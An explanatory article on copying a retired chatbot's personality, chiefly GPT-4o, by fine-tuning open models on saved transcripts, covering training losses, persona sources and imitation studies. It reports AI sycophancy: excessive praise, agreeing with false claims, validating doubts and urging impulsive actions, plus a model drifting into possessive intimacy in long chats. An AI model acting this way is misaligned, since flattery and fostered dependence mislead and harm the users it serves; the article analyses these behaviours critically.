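# Copying a Chatbot's Personality from User Transcripts, and Which Traits Transfer

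## What does it mean to copy a chatbot's personality from its transcripts?

A chatbot's personality, or persona, is the stable pattern of tone, values, self-description and habits that it shows across conversations. When a company withdraws a chatbot, users lose access to the model but keep any saved transcripts of their conversations. Some users train another, publicly downloadable model on those transcripts to try to recreate the old personality. People have tried this with GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew in February 2026. Researchers use the term distillation for training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

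How much of a chatbot's personality a student model can recover depends partly on where that personality came from. At least four things combine to produce the character a user meets, and a transcript records only the combined result.

### Where a personality comes from

A model's weights are the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training and are the same for every user. In *Lecture 13* of an online course on training chatbots, Lambert ranks ways of controlling a model's character by strength. A prompt that assigns a role works surprisingly well but fails easily when someone presses the model to drop the role. Character trained into the weights holds up better.

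The developer also places instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's first message, and users do not normally see them. According to Anthropic's *System prompts* page, every conversation in its Claude apps starts with one. Anthropic publishes one version for its current models but does not publish other versions, including those for chats with web search on. Its updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which programmers call the model, so the same weights can come across differently there.

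Stored memories are another source. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reads a user's past chats and condenses them into notes for later chats. In one of the company's examples, a user asks what to buy for underwater flash photography. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a generic checklist, but with memory it starts by naming the user's Sony camera, housing and strobes, which the question didn't mention. A user can easily feel known when reading the second reply, though the model's weights are the same in both cases.

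The conversation so far also affects how the model behaves, because the model processes all of it before each reply. Lambert describes research in which long, therapy-like conversations gradually pulled models away from their usual assistant character. By the sixteenth turn of one conversation, the model was writing "I want it to be just us, forever".

These layers are hard to tell apart even for the developer. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, and the company first tried to fix it with a new system prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who published a comparison of the old and new prompts, found that the old one included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preference as the conversation went on. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company changed the prompt late on a Sunday night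 and began restoring the previous model on Monday. Anyone who chatted with it throughout those days has replies from at least three combinations of weights and prompt, all labeled GPT-4o.

### From text predictor to chatbot

Developers begin with a base model, which they have trained only to continue text. The RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy. An instruct model, after further training on example questions and answers, replies that the capital is Paris.

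That further training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of example replies. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with SFT and then reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April 2025 update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to those signals, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the flattery worse. Someone rebuilding the model from transcripts has only the text the finished model produced, without any of these signals.

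Adjusting every weight of a large model takes expensive hardware. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) reduces the expense by freezing the original weights and learning a small correction to add to them. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, about 16.8 million numbers, LoRA at rank 16 learns two thin grids, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, whose product is the correction. The two thin grids contain about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the original. LoRA limits which numbers training can change, and it works with any of the training objectives below.

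### What the training rewards

SFT works on tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes. For a prompt x and an example reply made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability that the student, with weights θ, assigns to the next token of the example, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The sum includes only the tokens in the reply, so the model learns how to respond and not how to ask, as Lambert puts it in *Lecture 2*. When a conversation has several replies, the trainer can include all of them in the sum or only the last one.

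Suppose a user writes "I finished my first poem today" and the transcript's reply is "That's wonderful!", treated here as three tokens. If the student initially gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8, the three terms of the loss are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22, for a total of 3.22. (No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026) uses the same conversion in its rule of thumb that a loss of 2.3 per token means a probability of about 0.1.) Most of the loss comes from "wonderful", so training pushes hardest to raise its probability. If that probability rises to 0.4, the total loss falls to 1.83.

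The loss doesn't depend on whether the poem was good. A teacher that praises only good poems and a teacher that praises every poem could both have produced this exchange, and the loss would be the same. Distinguishing the two habits requires a range of examples that includes bad poems.

The x in the formula contains what the student sees, but the teacher may also have seen a system prompt and a page of memories. If someone trains a student on the underwater camera reply without the memory behind it, the loss rewards the student for naming a Sony camera to a person who never mentioned one.

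SFT also gives the student only positive examples, a limitation that Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SODA*. The student is trained on what the teacher wrote, but nothing shows it which of its own habits to drop. An instruct model starts with many such habits, and Chen and colleagues expect its wordiness and stylistic tics to persist through training in weaker form.

Preference optimisation supplies the missing half. It uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked chosen and one rejected. In its commonest form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss for one pair is

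L = − log σ( β log [p_θ(chosen | x) / p_ref(chosen | x)] − β log [p_θ(rejected | x) / p_ref(rejected | x)] )

The reference model p_ref is a frozen copy of the student from before this stage, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how far the student can move from the reference. Each ratio measures how much more likely a reply has become since the start of this stage. The loss falls as the gap between the two ratios widens, so the student learns the contrast between the two writers. The loss can fall even when the chosen reply becomes slightly less likely, as long as the rejected reply's probability drops more.

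Chen and colleagues built preference pairs with the teacher's replies as the chosen responses and the untrained student's own answers as the rejected ones. With GPT-5-Chat as teacher and four small open models as students, this method matched or beat a much more resource-intensive adversarial method in 15 of 16 comparisons. It suits someone with old transcripts because the student can generate all the rejected replies and no new replies are needed from the teacher.

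### Three kinds of access to a teacher

Someone with a teacher model's weights can run it on any prompt, inspect its internal activity, or keep using it instead of copying it. Nobody outside the company has the weights of a closed commercial model.

A weaker form of access gives the student the teacher's full output probabilities, meaning the chance the teacher gave to every possible next token at each position in a reply. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the standard objective, which measures the distance between the teacher's and student's distributions at each position and adds up the results. In the poem example, the teacher might have put 0.5 on "wonderful", 0.3 on "great" and 0.1 on "brave". A student that sees these probabilities learns from one exchange how the teacher weighted the alternatives.

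If the student is trained on sampled text alone, its data contains the word "wonderful" but not the probabilities the teacher gave to that word and the alternatives. The target becomes a probability of 1 on the sampled word and 0 on every other, and the objective reduces to the SFT loss above. The teacher's proportions will roughly reappear in the word counts over thousands of similar exchanges, but not for a question that somebody asked only once.

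Copying a chatbot from transcripts is a limited form of black-box distillation, which *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines as training on a teacher's text alone, typically text obtained by querying an API. Researchers with API access can choose their prompts and collect more responses, but a person with transcripts of a retired model has only the prompts they happened to type while it was available.

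The loss of a live teacher matters because a student that only imitates is trained only in situations the teacher reached. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, studied small models that learn to operate websites from a closed teacher's text. Once an imitating student makes a small error, it is in a situation the examples don't cover, and its errors compound. In a chat, the student gives a reply slightly out of character, the user responds to it, and the conversation moves further from what the transcripts cover.

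In one study, the teacher corrected the student's failures in wording close to the student's own. This method beat imitation and the other baselines by roughly 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points on the study's main test. It can't be used with a retired teacher, which is no longer available to make corrections.

Ishmam and Marino also measured which tokens account for the SFT loss when a student trains on a teacher's raw corrections. Most of the loss came from the teacher's explanations, whose wording was unfamiliar to the student. The tokens that fixed the mistake accounted for only a few percent. The task was web navigation, which differs greatly from companionship, so the figure may not carry over. Still, it gives a reason to expect plain SFT to train a student much more on how a teacher phrases things than on what the teacher decides.

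### Praise and agreement

Critics most often fault GPT-4o for sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. The word covers at least two behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) defines sycophantic agreement as repeating a user's false claim even though the model answers a neutral version of the question correctly. For example, a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks, and the model answers 5. Sycophantic praise is exaggerated flattery of the user, such as "You are brilliant", regardless of the answer that follows.

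A model can represent false agreement and compliments separately. Vennemeyer and colleagues located a direction in the model's internal activity for each behaviour and found the directions close to perpendicular. Strengthening one direction while the model was running increased the matching behaviour and left the other nearly unchanged. Most of the evidence comes from simple arithmetic and factual statements, though the separation also held in less scripted, multi-turn conversations. A copy may therefore reproduce the compliments without the false agreement, or the reverse.

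Sycophantic agreement is easier to measure than sycophantic praise. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, count how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer after the user objects. Praise can't be checked against a right answer in this way, because the appropriate amount depends on the person: congratulating a five-year-old on a sum is kind, but congratulating an engineer on the same sum is odd. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, therefore estimate how much praise the quality of a contribution and the person's expected ability would warrant, and count only the excess. Two veteran schoolteachers who independently labelled responses agreed only moderately with the researchers about what was excessive, so rates of sycophantic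 praise are less certain than rates of sycophantic agreement.

The two categories do not cover the whole problem either. OpenAI wrote that its April 2025 update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, and a reply can do any of these without complimenting the user or stating anything false.

### Four things a copy might recover

A copy can resemble the original chatbot in manner, ability, identity and dispositions. Manner includes rhythm, warmth, favourite phrases, emoji and reply length, and it is what a user describes by saying "It sounds just like the old one." Ability is what the model knows and can work out. Identity is what it states about itself, including its name and maker. Dispositions are how it would act in new situations, such as whether it would flatter, refuse, give way or object when a conversation moves beyond what the transcripts cover.

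Developers already change a chatbot's manner without changing its abilities. OpenAI lets users set ChatGPT to styles such as Friendly, Cynical or Efficient, and according to its help page, the setting does not change what ChatGPT can do. Similarly, a small student model could pick up a large teacher model's warmth without gaining the teacher's abilities.

Identity is probably the easiest of the four to produce. A student needs only a few tokens to call itself GPT-4o, and a line in a system prompt can make it do so without training. But a transcript may contain no example of the model naming itself if nobody asked. The student's answer to "who are you?" is therefore weak evidence about whether it copied the other three.

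A chatbot's manner can also change while its disposition stays the same. In an example from Lambert's lecture, researchers fine-tuned one open model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, into sarcastic, caring, casual and poetic versions, then asked each where to buy steroids. The versions sounded very different, but they all refused, as the original model did. A user who judged them by tone would not have noticed that they shared this behavior.

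Good results on other measures don't show what a model's disposition is either. Before the April 2025 release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new GPT-4o looked good and trial users seemed to like it, but none of the company's deployment checks tested for sycophancy. Even a test for the right trait can miss it if the questions are on the wrong subject. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2026) found excessive praise in 0.3% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's responses to chemistry questions and 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning.

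## How are users rebuilding GPT-4o, and what do their transcripts leave out?

GPT-4o changed repeatedly while people were using it, so anyone copying it has to ask which version their transcripts come from. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT in May 2024 and says it released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year.

### From the flattering update to the last shutdown

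The most notorious of these versions was also one of the shortest-lived. OpenAI released it on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including new uses of user feedback and memory. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had warned that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first public explanation, described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributed them to too much focus on short-term feedback.

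Few saved transcripts can contain much output from the April update, since it was fully live for only a few days. But rolling it back didn't rid GPT-4o of sycophancy, a risk OpenAI's staff had been discussing for some time before the update. Logs from other months may still contain plenty of flattery.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. The next day Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, predicted a "small but determined rush" to third-party apps that use the model through the API. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, and later explained that some of them needed more time to move their creative work and preferred the model's "conversational style and warmth" (OpenAI, 2026).

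The same announcement, dated 29 January 2026, gave two weeks' notice of GPT-4o's final removal from ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) estimated in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that this was about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The figure is a poor measure of how many people had once relied on GPT-4o, because by then only paying users could select it.

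GPT-4o stayed available for longer in organisations' customised chatbots and through the API. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* gives the later date for the chatbots, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the API dates, which the company has since extended to cover the last two versions.

| Where people could use GPT-4o | Shutdown date |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chats | 13 February 2026 |
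| API, chatgpt-4o-latest | 17 February 2026 |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu, inside Custom GPTs | 3 April 2026 |
| API, version of May 2024 | 23 October 2026 |
| API, versions of August and November 2024 | 14 January 2027 |

The second row matters most to people who miss the chatbot, because chatgpt-4o-latest changed along with the model in ChatGPT. The two versions that still work in December 2026 are frozen copies from 2024. They predate the flattering update and probably differ from the model users talked to in GPT-4o's last year. OpenAI announced their shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months in advance. In its policy, the company promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns call for a faster schedule.

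### Prompting another model or renting the old one

The simplest way to bring the persona back is to prompt a newer model, without changing its weights. A user gives the model a description of the old chatbot, along with notes or excerpts from past conversations. ChatGPT does something similar by default, because old GPT-4o conversations now continue on newer models. The new model processes GPT-4o's earlier replies before writing its own, so those replies serve as examples of how to respond. Like any prompted role, though, the persona may fail when someone challenges it.

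Other services sell access to the original weights through the API. gpt4oll charges $4 a month to users who use their own OpenAI key and pay OpenAI for usage, and $28 a month for its top plan. *Lazarus AI Chat*, listed on Product Hunt, advertises the "same model you loved", with memory across conversations and a way to import ChatGPT history. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reported that some users were building their own versions at home on the same API.

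Users who rent GPT-4o through the API get the model's own abilities and dispositions, which no copy is guaranteed to have. But they get one of the older versions, without ChatGPT's system prompt or memory system, and have to rely on their imported history to compensate. Their access also ends when OpenAI shuts down the model's API, although OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity after that date.

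In August 2024, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-4o on their own data (*Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*, 2024). It closed the fine-tuning platform to new customers in May 2026 and will stop accepting new training jobs from remaining customers on 6 January 2027. A fine-tuned GPT-4o shuts down when the version it was built on does, so fine-tuning would not have preserved anyone's companion for long. A user who wants a copy that no company can switch off needs a student model with downloadable weights.

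### From an export to a model on a home computer

Fine-tuning such a student takes five steps: export, convert, clean, train and run. *Keep4o* is a set of open-source scripts for these steps, designed to reproduce GPT-4o's tone, the structure of its answers, and its habits of asking for clarification, refusing requests and calling tools. It is part of MirrorFlow, a larger toolkit that people can also use to train a model on their own messages so that it writes like them.

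The user requests an export in ChatGPT's settings. According to Epoch AI, which runs a tool for analysing these files, OpenAI emails a download link within a few minutes to a few hours. Older archives held every conversation in one file. A developer reported in the forum thread *Decoding Exported Data by Parsing conversations.json and/or chat.html* that the format changed in mid-February, around the time of the retirement, and that exports could now arrive as several numbered files. A script written for a single file can fail on these exports.

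Next, a script converts the archive into training examples, each pairing a stretch of conversation with the reply that followed. This takes some judgement because the export stores each conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another reply. A script that follows only the final branch leaves out the replies the user rejected. Keep4o works mainly with text, so photographs discussed in a conversation may also be missing from the examples.

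Keep4o has an optional cleaning step in which another language model goes through the examples and the script saves a second, cleaned dataset. This can remove broken or useless examples, but it can also change what the student learns. If the cleaning model rewrites replies, the student partly learns that model's style, and if it deletes replies it rates as poor, the student sees some habits more or less often. Cleaning is also a privacy risk when the model runs on someone else's servers. Keep4o's documentation includes a warning that exports are highly private, though MirrorFlow's author also invites users to send in their whole archives as training data.

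MirrorFlow's *Fine-tuning the Model* gives the default training settings. The script trains a 30-billion-parameter instruct model from Alibaba's Qwen family, passing over the data three times. It uses QLoRA, a version of LoRA that also compresses the frozen weights to save memory, at rank 16. Two of the defaults limit what the copy can learn and what its maker can know about it.

The first is a maximum length of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 English words. If messages average 150 words, only about ten fit. The student model therefore trains on long conversations only in pieces or with parts missing, so it has little chance to learn how GPT-4o's manner developed over the course of one.

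The second is that the script sets no conversations aside for evaluation unless the user supplies some. Training loss will fall whether the student learns a habit or memorises particular replies, so nobody can tell which has happened without testing it on conversations it hasn't trained on. The risk of memorisation grows with each pass over the data, and MirrorFlow's worked example for a single consumer graphics card makes eight passes.

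Other builders have made very different choices. In *Fabled-Gemma4-31B*, Lambent describes training Google's open model Gemma 4 31B on personal conversations with a GPT-4o persona named Fable. The run took 14 to 15 hours on one professional graphics card. Lambent used LoRA-style training at rank 256, sixteen times MirrorFlow's default, and a learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, 200 times smaller. Two people who say they fine-tuned a model on their GPT-4o logs can therefore have changed their models by very different amounts.

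Lambent also trained this student model to predict the user's messages as well as the chatbot's replies. That could make a copy seem to know its user better, for reasons unrelated to GPT-4o.

A model can learn unintended behavior from what its training transcripts leave out. Gemma 4 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but the GPT-4o conversations used to train it contained no such reasoning. Lambent noticed that the trained model stopped writing out its reasoning after a few turns, then resumed when asked about it.

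The last step is to run the finished student. At 16 bits per weight, a 31-billion-parameter model takes up about 62 gigabytes, more than consumer graphics cards hold. Compressing it to 4 bits per weight reduces that to about 16 gigabytes, but the compressed model may differ slightly from the one that came out of training. It also starts with no system prompt or memories unless the user writes them.

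### "He came back 100%"

The strongest claim of success comes from a guide on the code-sharing site GitHub, *How I fine-tuned my own AI companion from scratch*. Its author had a companion called Luca on GPT-4o. After OpenAI retired the model, the author trained Gemma 4 31B on 16,050 conversations, ran it on a home PC and reported, "He came back 100%."

The author is well placed to judge Luca's manner, because a person who has read thousands of a chatbot's replies will notice a wrong rhythm or a missing joke. But the author knew which model was answering and hoped to recognise Luca in it, and the percentage isn't based on any measurement. The author also presumably talked to the copy about the usual things in the usual way, and the copy should do best in those conversations because they are where the training data is densest. Familiarity with Luca doesn't help much in judging how the copy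 would respond to a kind of request that Luca never received.

People whose copies disappointed them have less reason to publish a guide, so the public record makes the average attempt look more successful than it is. Lambent's page includes no evaluation of Fable. Project-4o, a community effort to build a small model with GPT-4o's feel, planned to apply LoRA to student models of 3 to 7 billion parameters but has not published a release.

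Testimony from the wider campaign to save GPT-4o suggests the opposite. The #Keep4o Community (2026) cites a survey of 645 people in which 90% of those with health conditions or disabilities had looked for an alternative. Of those who tried one, 95% said other models could not replace GPT-4o. Most respondents cared enough about GPT-4o to answer a survey about losing it, and the campaign was using the results to demand its return. Their answers also concern replacements in general, so they don't directly contradict the Luca report.

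Users who notice a change in a chatbot's personality can also be mistaken about what changed. Campaigners described GPT-4o's successors as "cold" and "robotic". According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), no known published study had measured such claims. The paper clinically assessed several GPT generations and, as its title indicates, did not find that empathy had changed.

As of December 2026, no controlled test of a copy made from a real user's logs is known, though one would not be hard to design. The builder could hold back a few hundred conversations from training and collect replies to them from the copy, from the untrained student with a good description of the persona, and from one of the GPT-4o versions still in the API. The user would then compare the replies without knowing their source. The test needs the untrained student because a prompt alone might explain most of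 the resemblance. A second round would use requests unlike anything in the log. The API's GPT-4o is an imperfect comparison because of its age, and it can be used only until 14 January 2027.

### Missing context and mixed authorship

Transcripts leave out much of what GPT-4o was responding to, including the hidden system prompt. The April 2025 version that Willison published told the model to adapt to each user's tone, so one person's transcripts show GPT-4o as it had adjusted to that person. A student model trained on them may use that adjusted manner with everyone.

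Transcripts that leave out a user's stored memories can mislead a student model about when to flatter. OpenAI has seen cases in which stored memories made sycophancy worse, though it has no evidence that memory increases it broadly. If GPT-4o praised a business plan extravagantly because of a stored note that the user needed encouragement, a student that never sees the note may learn to praise business plans in general.

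Lambent tried to fill this gap by having the Gemma model, before fine-tuning, write synthetic memories in Fable's voice, then placing them at the start of each stretch of conversation. Lambent worried that a student trained to mention facts missing from its context would learn to make facts up. The method is sensible, but the memories are Gemma's reconstruction of the information GPT-4o might have had. Lambent also computed the loss on the input, so the student probably trained on Gemma's prose as well as GPT-4o's.

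Some replies in a GPT-4o log may not come from GPT-4o. In September 2025, Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, responded to complaints about GPT-4o by saying that OpenAI was testing a system that could switch to GPT-5 or a reasoning model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said the system switched models message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model only when asked.

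In *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models*, Lex (2025) examined 48 exchanges and their metadata. When the user wrote "Distil that last reply for me", the selected model answered. When the user wrote "That's amazing, Nexus. Distil it now for me", using a pet name for the chatbot, gpt-5-chat-safety answered instead. Lex was using GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o, and a single pair of messages can't show whether the praise, the name or something earlier in the chat caused the switch. Still, the switch fits Turley's description and suggests that mild affection could be enough to trigger it.

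From September 2025, this contamination was most likely in affectionate exchanges, which are the ones someone rebuilding a companion most wants to recover. The technical data that Lex examined included the name of the model that wrote each reply. If an export includes the same field, whoever converts it can remove the replies that GPT-4o did not write. Old threads that the user continued after February 2026 need the same check.

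### Who keeps logs, and of what

Even a log with perfect labels would be a skewed sample of GPT-4o's behaviour, because users decide what goes into it. They abandon conversations that go badly and delete some of them. They also learn which prompts work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts from the campaign, describes users who had spent substantial time learning GPT-4o's quirks and developing elaborate ways of prompting it. Because their later transcripts come from practised users, they lack GPT-4o's responses to the clumsy questions a newcomer would ask.

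Refusals become rare in the same way, because a user who has learned which requests GPT-4o turns down stops making them. Keep4o lists refusal habits among the traits it tries to copy, but a student model can't learn much about where the limits were from a log with six refusals. On most sensitive requests, the student will behave as Qwen's or Google's developers trained it to.

The users who have both the logs and a motive to rebuild GPT-4o are also unusual. In the study of campaign posts, 27% expressed a relational attachment to GPT-4o, such as companionship. Many of the others expressed anger about losing a work tool or about how OpenAI had treated its customers. Someone who spends days training a model to recover a named companion is probably in the attached group, and their logs will contain far more intimate conversation than GPT-4o's traffic as a whole.

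To build the WildChat dataset, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public a free chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in return for permission to record and publish the conversations. They collected about a million conversations from roughly 200,000 users, an average of about five per person, compared with 16,050 from Luca's author.

WildChat avoids several of the gaps in a personal export. The researchers reached the models through the API, so they knew which model had answered, and ChatGPT's memories didn't affect the replies. They also kept the records themselves, so users couldn't remove bad conversations afterwards. A student model trained on WildChat, as one of the team's own was, learns from a chatbot's replies to many different users.

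It is still a sample of volunteers. The chatbot was on Hugging Face, a site that mostly attracts software developers, and it required no account, which may have drawn people who wanted to discuss sensitive things anonymously. The original collection also contains no GPT-4o conversations, so readers can use it to see what a broad log looks like, but not to fill in the missing parts of Luca.

### When a skewed log makes a skewed copy

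An invented example shows how much selection could matter. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10% of all its replies, but in 40% of its replies in emotional chats, which make up 5% of its traffic. Emotional chats then account for 2 of the 10 percentage points (0.05 × 0.40), and ordinary chats account for the other 8. The flattery rate in ordinary chats is therefore about 8.4% (0.08 / 0.95).

Now suppose that a devoted user's log is 80% emotional chats. The share of flattering replies in it is

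0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.084 ≈ 0.34

Counting flattery in this log would give a rate of about one in three replies, over three times the model's true rate, even though the model responded to this user exactly as it did to everyone else in the same kind of chat.

A student trained on the log doesn't necessarily learn to flatter in 34% of all chats. The SFT loss is lowest when the student gives each reply the right probability given the conversation before it. If the student can tell emotional chats from ordinary ones, that means flattering in 40% of emotional chats and 8.4% of ordinary ones. The mixture in the log changes how many examples of each kind the student sees, but not these optimal rates. With enough ordinary chats in the data, such a student would flatter at the original's overall rate of 10% on the original's traffic.

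Learning to distinguish the two kinds of chat reduces the student's loss very little. If each reply is a single choice between flattering and not flattering, a student with the correct flattery rate for each kind of chat has an average loss of about 0.596 on this log. A student that flatters 34% of the time in every chat has a loss of about 0.639, which is only 0.043 more per reply. By comparison, a 200-token reply has a total loss of about 200, at a typical loss of around 1 per token. Training will fix many larger errors in wording first, and a short run on little data may stop before the student has learned to separate the two kinds of chat.

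Several features of the home-made copies make overgeneralising more likely. The log may contain so few ordinary chats that the student hardly learns from them. The 2,048-token cutoff may remove the memory or earlier messages that made a chat emotional, so the student cannot distinguish it from an ordinary one. Making every reply more flattering may also be easier for a limited LoRA correction to learn than flattering only in some contexts. If the log contains no ordinary chats, the student's behaviour in them will depend on its original habits and on how far the new ones spread.

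A builder can reduce the risk by keeping the dull conversations about spreadsheets and recipes, giving them more weight in training, and testing the copy on them separately. The user's own impression is a poor substitute for that test. In the invented example, a copy that learned a single rate would flatter in 34% of chats on any topic. The original flattered in 40% of emotional chats, so the copy's maker, who mostly has emotional chats, would find it slightly more restrained. But in chats about spreadsheets, the copy would flatter four times as often as the original did.

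## How much of a chatbot's manner and ability does imitation copy?

People were copying ChatGPT from shared conversations long before anyone tried to rebuild GPT-4o. By early 2023, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's replies and reported results close to ChatGPT's. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) did the same but used stricter tests. Their copies sounded a lot like ChatGPT but did no better on tests of knowledge and skill than the models they started from.

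### Copying ChatGPT in 2023

Gudibande and colleagues combined about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on the website ShareGPT with roughly 37,000 answers from two other public sources. They used SFT to train models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on this data, cutting conversations into blocks of 2,048 tokens, the same length as MirrorFlow's default limit. About 70 crowd workers then compared the copies' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the copies' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better.

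On benchmarks of general knowledge, factual questions and programming, however, the copies scored no higher than the same models before imitation training, and sometimes lower. Training on more conversations didn't raise the scores, but starting from a larger model did. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the copy both opened with an overview, gave a list and finished with a summary. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right and the copy's was entirely wrong, but a rater who didn't know the subject could miss the difference because both answers were confident and well organised.

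The researchers also measured manner directly by comparing each model's answers with ChatGPT's to the same prompts. ChatGPT's answers to the same prompt vary, so the researchers used a second ChatGPT answer as a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT answer | Untrained LLaMA | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
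| Ends with a summary when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The copies fully matched ChatGPT's tone after training on 20 million tokens, but they needed far more text to match its use of lists. If Luca's 16,050 conversations were about as long as the average WildChat conversation, Luca's author had about 18 million tokens of chatbot replies, roughly as much text as the smallest training set in the table.

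The copies also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. They produced less toxic text as training went on because they learned to decline requests the way ChatGPT did. Learning this requires training data that contains refusals, and an experienced user's log has few of them.

Ability transferred much better when the researchers tried to copy a single skill. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, one of their benchmarks. Training on these alone raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score on that benchmark from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training the same model on the broad mixture of conversations instead lowered its score to 15.

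Gudibande and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it to bring out what it already has. Six thousand examples can teach a model to answer trivia in a few words, but they can't supply facts it never learned. Training a model on the answers of a better-informed one can even do harm, because imitating confident answers to questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to guess.

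They attribute the score's drop to 15 to conversational training data that doesn't match the benchmark. A companion chatbot's logs resemble a trivia test even less than ShareGPT does, so a copy trained on those logs might also get worse at factual questions.

In *WILDCHAT*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with their own log of public conversations. They trained Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on the conversations collected up to July 2023 and called the result WildLlama. They tested it on MT-bench, a set of two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10.

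| Model | Average | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 6.13 | 6.68 | 5.57 |
| Llama-2 Chat 7B | 6.26 | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| WildLlama 7B | 6.35 | 6.80 | 5.90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 7.94 | 8.06 | 7.81 |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 8.96 | 9.03 |

WildLlama scored slightly higher than the other open models but well below GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose replies it was trained on. It was strongest at role-play and coding and weaker at extracting information from a text. The gap in ability may be larger than the difference in scores, since Gudibande and colleagues found that GPT-4 as a judge rated imitation models nearly as generously as their crowd workers did.

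Imitation did worst on the second turn. WildLlama lost 0.90 points between the first and second questions, and Vicuna, another model trained on ChatGPT conversations, lost 1.11. Llama-2 Chat, which Meta had also trained on human preferences, lost only 0.29. This pattern fits the concern that a purely imitative model's small errors add up as a conversation continues, though the test had only two turns and the models differ in other ways.

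### What stronger students changed

The 2023 result no longer holds as a general rule. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) describes text-only distillation as a serious commercial threat that lets competitors reproduce a model's abilities at a fraction of the cost. Student models now start from much better base models, which Gudibande and colleagues had identified as the more promising route. Teachers' outputs also often include written reasoning, so a student can imitate the steps as well as the answer.

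Manner and ability are harder to separate in this kind of training. Ngo and Chattopadhyay describe work by Lippmann and Yang, who found that students' gains in reasoning came largely from copying the style of the teacher's reasoning. Lippmann and Yang built a dataset in which every response had the same framing. Students improved more from it than from the original data, which contained complex reasoning by a stronger model. Setting out a problem in a certain order is a matter of style, but it also helps a model solve the problem.

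Students can copy working habits too. In *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) compared ten AI coding agents by the order in which they searched, read, edited and tested code. One of them, SWE-agent-LM-32B, is a student trained on recorded work sessions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both had an unusual tendency to create a file and immediately run a test. On a scale from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap, they were 0.25 apart, while different generations within one model family were on average 0.52 apart. This is only one teacher-student pair. Resembling the teacher also had little to do with success, as the student shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns when it solved a task and 19.3% when it failed.

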